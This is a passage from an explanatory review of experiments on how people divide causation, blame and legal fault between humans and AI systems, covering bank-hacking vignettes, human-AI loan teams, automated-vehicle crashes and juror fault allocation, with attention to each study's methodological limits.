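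| Role | Human: cause | AI: cause | Human: blame | AI: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the other to hack the bank | 82 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| Hacks the bank as instructed | 84 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Asks the other to "generate money quickly" | 51 | 27 | 50 | 26 |
| Decides to hack the bank after that request | 93 | 80 | 94 | 74 |

In every role, participants rated a human as more causal and more blameworthy than an AI, but they did not think the human made more difference to the outcome. For example, when one party told the other to hack the bank, participants rated the likelihood of the theft without that instruction at 24 if a human gave it and 31 if an AI did. Neither this difference nor those in the other roles were statistically significant. The but-for test therefore cannot explain why people saw the human as more of a cause.

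Carro and Lagnado suggest that people consider an AI less autonomous, particularly when it follows instructions, but they did not measure this belief directly. They also recruited participants for the two studies separately, and those in the role-swapped study were about seven years older on average, so some of the difference in how participants judged the human and the AI could come from differences between the groups.

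### A human partner or an AI partner

The human and the AI in the bank story did different steps. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) instead studied mistakes by teams whose members did the same job. Across four studies, 1,801 people read about a pair that processed bank loans. For some, the pair was a human and an AI, and for others it was two humans. An audit traced a mistake to the pair, such as discriminating against applicants, but did not identify which member had made it. Participants then divided responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100.

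| Study | Participants | Whose share | With an AI partner | With a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Their own | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2 | 602 | Another employee's | About 65 | About 53 |
| 3 | 296 | Their own | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4 | 601 | Their own | 55.6 | 45.3 |
| 4 | 601 | Another employee's | 64.1 | 55.1 |

The human's share of responsibility was higher with an AI partner than with a human partner in all four studies. In the second, this was true whether the team had falsified clients' finances or only misnumbered files. In the first, however, participants with an AI partner still held the AI slightly more responsible than themselves.

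In the second study, the human's share of responsibility rose by 12 points, and perceived autonomy accounted for about 5 of them. But participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have adjusted that rating to justify their first answer. The researchers found no evidence that the AI's perceived mental abilities or a threat to people's self-worth explained the effect.

Nyilasy and colleagues argue that splitting the blame evenly would have been rational because the stories gave no reason to favour the human or the AI. But the stories did not say whether the human had the authority to overrule the AI, and a participant might reasonably have guessed that they did. The results therefore do not show that people blame a human unfairly when they know exactly who did what.

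### Why other studies find the AI blamed more

In two studies reported in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), Franklin, Awad and Lagnado had 198 and 317 participants read about crashes caused by the same driving mistakes. Some read that a human was driving and others that the car drove itself. Participants blamed the automated driver more and considered it more of a cause, even though they thought an automated driver was more likely to make a mistake. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard, but they had no data to test this.

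In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) studied cars in which a human and a machine shared control, one as the main driver and the other as backup. In one kind of crash, both made a mistake: the main driver failed to avoid a pedestrian and the backup failed to intervene. People blamed the machine less than the human, whichever was the main driver. In the first study, the gap was about 17 points on a 100-point scale.

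The machine received less blame because a human was present. In the second study, the average rating of blame and causal responsibility for the machine was 76 in a fully automated car, 60 when it was the main driver with a human backup, and 49 when it was the backup to a human. Participants considered the human and the machine equally competent, so a belief that the machine was a worse driver does not explain the difference.

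When only the backup driver made a mistake, by steering a car off a safe course and into the pedestrian, people blamed a human backup and a machine backup about equally. Which driver was human also didn't matter when the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

The two sets of results are therefore compatible. People may judge a lone machine more harshly than a lone human, but shift responsibility to the human when both make a mistake. This doesn't explain why they judge the lone machine more harshly.

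The results also depend on how researchers ask about blame. Franklin's participants each rated only one kind of driver, so they could blame the machine more without blaming a human less. Nyilasy's participants had to divide a fixed total, so any reluctance to hold an AI responsible would raise the human's share, even if they did not think the human had behaved worse. Carro and Lagnado avoided this problem by using separate scales.

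### Ratings as evidence about jurors

Such ratings can help predict which arguments will persuade a jury. They may matter even if a case never reaches trial because, as Tobia and colleagues point out, people consider the likely verdict when they negotiate settlements. But majority opinion cannot establish who caused a harm. If the caseworker never opened the file and had no part in the decision, she did not cause the benefit refusal, even if 80% of people thought she did.

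Ratings can also change even when the relevant facts stay the same. In another of Carro and Lagnado's studies, the AI consisted of a language model that planned the theft and a separate tool that carried it out. The user's average causal rating fell from 51 to 25, although he made the same vague request as before. A lawyer could influence jurors just by describing the AI as two components.

Real jurors would also know more than these participants, because they would hear from experts on both sides and discuss the evidence with one another. Jurors' views of AI may also have changed since the older experiments. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* quotes Bernstein as saying that these perceptions are "evolving quickly along with the technology".

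None of these experiments tests the benefit office's main argument, that a caseworker who never saw the claim would have refused it too. Researchers could test it by keeping the program's mistake the same and telling one group that the caseworker would have paid the claim and another that she would have refused it. Asking separately about causation, harm, liability and damages would also show whether people treat her likely refusal as relevant to all four.

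### When jurors cannot blame the AI

Under American law, an AI system cannot be a defendant, so jurors must assign any fault to people or companies. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested what happens to the blame people would have given the AI. They taught 199 Americans simplified legal tests for fault, including the but-for test. Each participant then divided fault in two stories among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI itself.

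About 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one story. The researchers then told everyone that the AI could not legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 cases where participants had blamed the AI, they did not move all of its share to the company, and they gave the victim or the user more fault than before.

Some of this increase is arithmetic, because the AI's share had to go to someone else. In a story about an editor who gave an unpublished manuscript to an AI, three participants initially gave the author 10%, the company 40%, the editor 35% and the AI 15%. One then moved the AI's whole share to the company. Another increased everyone's share in proportion, to 12%, 47% and 41%. The third gave the author 25%, the company 30% and the editor 45%, which lowered the company's share. After allowing for proportional increases, the researchers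 found that fault had shifted to the victim or the user in 26 of 95 cases. Everyone received the new instruction, so some of these shifts may have come from participants changing their minds when they answered again.

In the benefit case, the same shift could reduce what the man recovers. Jurors who had blamed the program might decide that he should have explained his back payment more clearly. Most American states reduce a claimant's compensation by his share of the fault, and some award nothing if that share reaches 50%.

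Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether people change their findings when they know about such rules. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a legal threshold after participants learned about it, compared with 3 of 131 in groups that did not. One participant, told that a victim with 50% of the fault would receive nothing, reduced the victim's share from 50% to 49% and gave the same reasons as before.
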